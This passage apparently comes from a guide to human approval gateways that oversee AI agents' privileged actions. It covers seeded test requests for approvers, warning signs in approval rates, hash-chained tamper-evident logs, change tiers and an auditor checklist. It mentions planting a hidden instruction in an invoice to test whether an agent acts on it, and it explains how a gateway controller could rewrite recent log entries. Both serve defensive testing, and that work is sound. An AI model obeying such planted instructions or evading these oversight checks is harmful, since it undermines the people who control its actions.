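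The benefit did not spread to other targets. In another experiment, when the students looked for two letters but the extra trials contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. If every seeded request is a deletion, approvers may become more alert to deletions but no more alert to fraudulent payments. The evidence for any benefit is also mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

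If testing makes approvers more alert, the measured miss rate holds only while the tests continue. An operator who tests intensively for a month and then stops could not rely on that month's rate afterward.

The extra load is small but not negligible. In the earlier queue example, two tests a day lengthen the average wait from 10 minutes to about 10.6, and eight a day, or 4 per cent, lengthen it to 13.

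With two tests a day, about 99 of every 100 bad requests Okafor sees are fake. Okafor may start to treat a suspicious request as a game to win and forget that a real one means somebody may be attacking the agent. The gateway should reveal a test only after Okafor has decided. When Okafor refuses a dangerous request that isn't a test, the gateway should send it to someone who will investigate. Buser and colleagues advise airports to also keep running covert tests. A tester can do the same for the gateway by hiding an instruction in an invoice, addressed to a decoy account, and watching what the agent and the approver do.

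### Approval rates and other signs

A high approval rate alone does not show whether an approver is reviewing requests carefully. An approver who refused every harmful request and accepted everything else would approve 99.99 per cent of the agent's requests, while one who clicked "approve" without looking would approve 100 per cent. In more than half of all months no harmful request arrives, so their records would be identical. With two seeded tests a day, the difference would be obvious within a week.

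A long run of approvals is also ambiguous, because a perfect approver would average about 10,000 approvals between refusals. Yu and colleagues, who found rising approval among people reviewing agents' code, propose that a second person inspect the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. At a gateway, a sample of 30 approvals from such a run will almost never contain a harmful one, but it can show that the approver accepted requests whose previews showed "unknown" or never opened the evidence.

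| What to record | Warning sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate per person | One approver refuses far less than colleagues on the same queue | That person gets easier requests |
| Time from opening a draft to deciding | It falls, or is no longer for complicated requests | A clearer screen, or more experience |
| Runs of approvals | Quick decisions with the evidence unopened | Familiar, routine work |
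| Age of the queue and approvals per hour | Approvals speed up whenever the queue grows | Approvers deal with simple requests first |
| Standing permissions | Their number and age increase, and nobody removes any | More agents or more services |
| Emergency access | People use it more often, or when the queue is long | Real outages |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Review time should be measured from when the approver opens the draft. Measuring from when the draft arrives would include time in the queue, which could be mistaken for careful reading.

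Several of these signs may change together. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions accumulate, teams remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and the workload grows while the review rules stay the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all respond to the same pressure and weaken the controls. Somebody therefore needs to review the whole table at once, perhaps every quarter.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever their managers measure. An approver can refuse a few harmless requests if the manager counts refusals, or leave the screen open if the manager times decisions. Seeded tests are harder to game, but a manager needs many results to judge one person fairly. Buser and colleagues recommend a minimum reliability for scores that have consequences for individuals, and their screeners needed an average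 of 214 tests to reach it. At two tests a day, that takes more than three months.

### Keeping a log that nobody can quietly rewrite

All these records are worthless if an attacker, or an embarrassed employee, can edit them. A tamper-evident log uses the hash chain described earlier:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function.

Someone who controls the gateway can change an old log entry and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the last hundred entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. In both cases the only remaining evidence is a copy of the latest hash saved beforehand where the gateway can't change it. The copies can go to a separate account that accepts new hashes but never lets anyone overwrite old ones. If the gateway sends a copy every hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of entries without leaving a mismatch,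 so it makes sense to send one after every privileged action.

A complete log may conflict with a duty to erase personal data. To allow erasure, Kodathala's aiAuthZ clears an entry's encrypted contents but keeps its row, so the chain remains unbroken.

The chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the last outside copy, but not that the entry was true or that the gateway recorded everything it did. The daily comparison with the endpoint's own records catches some false or missing entries.

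### Changes that call for a fresh assessment

AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes to an agent into three tiers. Minor changes to a prompt's wording need only automated tests. A new tool integration or a restructured prompt also needs a colleague's review. A new model, a new category of tool, more autonomy or a change to the guardrails needs approval from a technical lead and a business owner. AWS puts changes to logging in the lowest tier, which is too low for a gateway because someone who can switch off logging can hide everything else they do.

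AWS does not list changes of staff, but for a gateway they matter as much as changes of software:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | The estimate of the harmful share, and seeded tests with explanations that the new model wrote |
| New tool or endpoint | The scoring, the preview and the search for other routes |
| New policy | The daily tests, and a replay of last month's requests to see which decisions change |
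| Update to the gateway or login service | The whole schedule of proof tests |
| New approver | Training and at least 29 seeded tests before working alone |
| Departing approver | Removal of the person's keys, and a check that the old device no longer works |

A training queue could give a new approver 29 seeded requests in a day, but having so many bad requests in the queue would inflate the approver's score. The operator should use only tests run at the normal rate to estimate the miss probability.

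HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* treats control of access to software functions as part of managing change. For the gateway, this means nobody should be able to edit the policy alone. AWS also recommends testing each quarter whether the team can return to the previous version. After a gateway rollback, the team should check that the old version has not restored an old token or permission.

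### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor should choose the samples personally and see failed tests as well as successful ones. A year of daily tests without a failure may mean the tests cannot fail. Some of the evidence would help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full records to the auditor in confidence.

| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
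|---|---|
| The list of privileged endpoints is complete | The scored list, its owner and last review date, and the permissions of every current credential |
| The gateway is the only route | The endpoint's own credential list, and a failed connection from the agent's machine while the auditor watches |
| Every action had an approval | One month of the endpoint's records, matched to the gateway's |
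| Each approval works once, for one action | Results of the expired, altered and reused approval tests, with repairs |
| Failures lead to refusal | Records of the latest tests with an unavailable approver and a faulty gateway |
| Approvers notice harmful requests | Each person's seeded tests: number, type, difficulty and misses |
| Scrutiny is not declining | Decision times, queue age and inspections of long runs over the past year |
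| Exceptions are under control | The owner, limits and expiry date of each standing permission, and a review of each emergency access |
| The log is intact | Hashes from the outside store, which the auditor compares with a fresh calculation |
| Changes led to new tests | The list of changes to models, tools, policy and staff, with the test results that followed each one |
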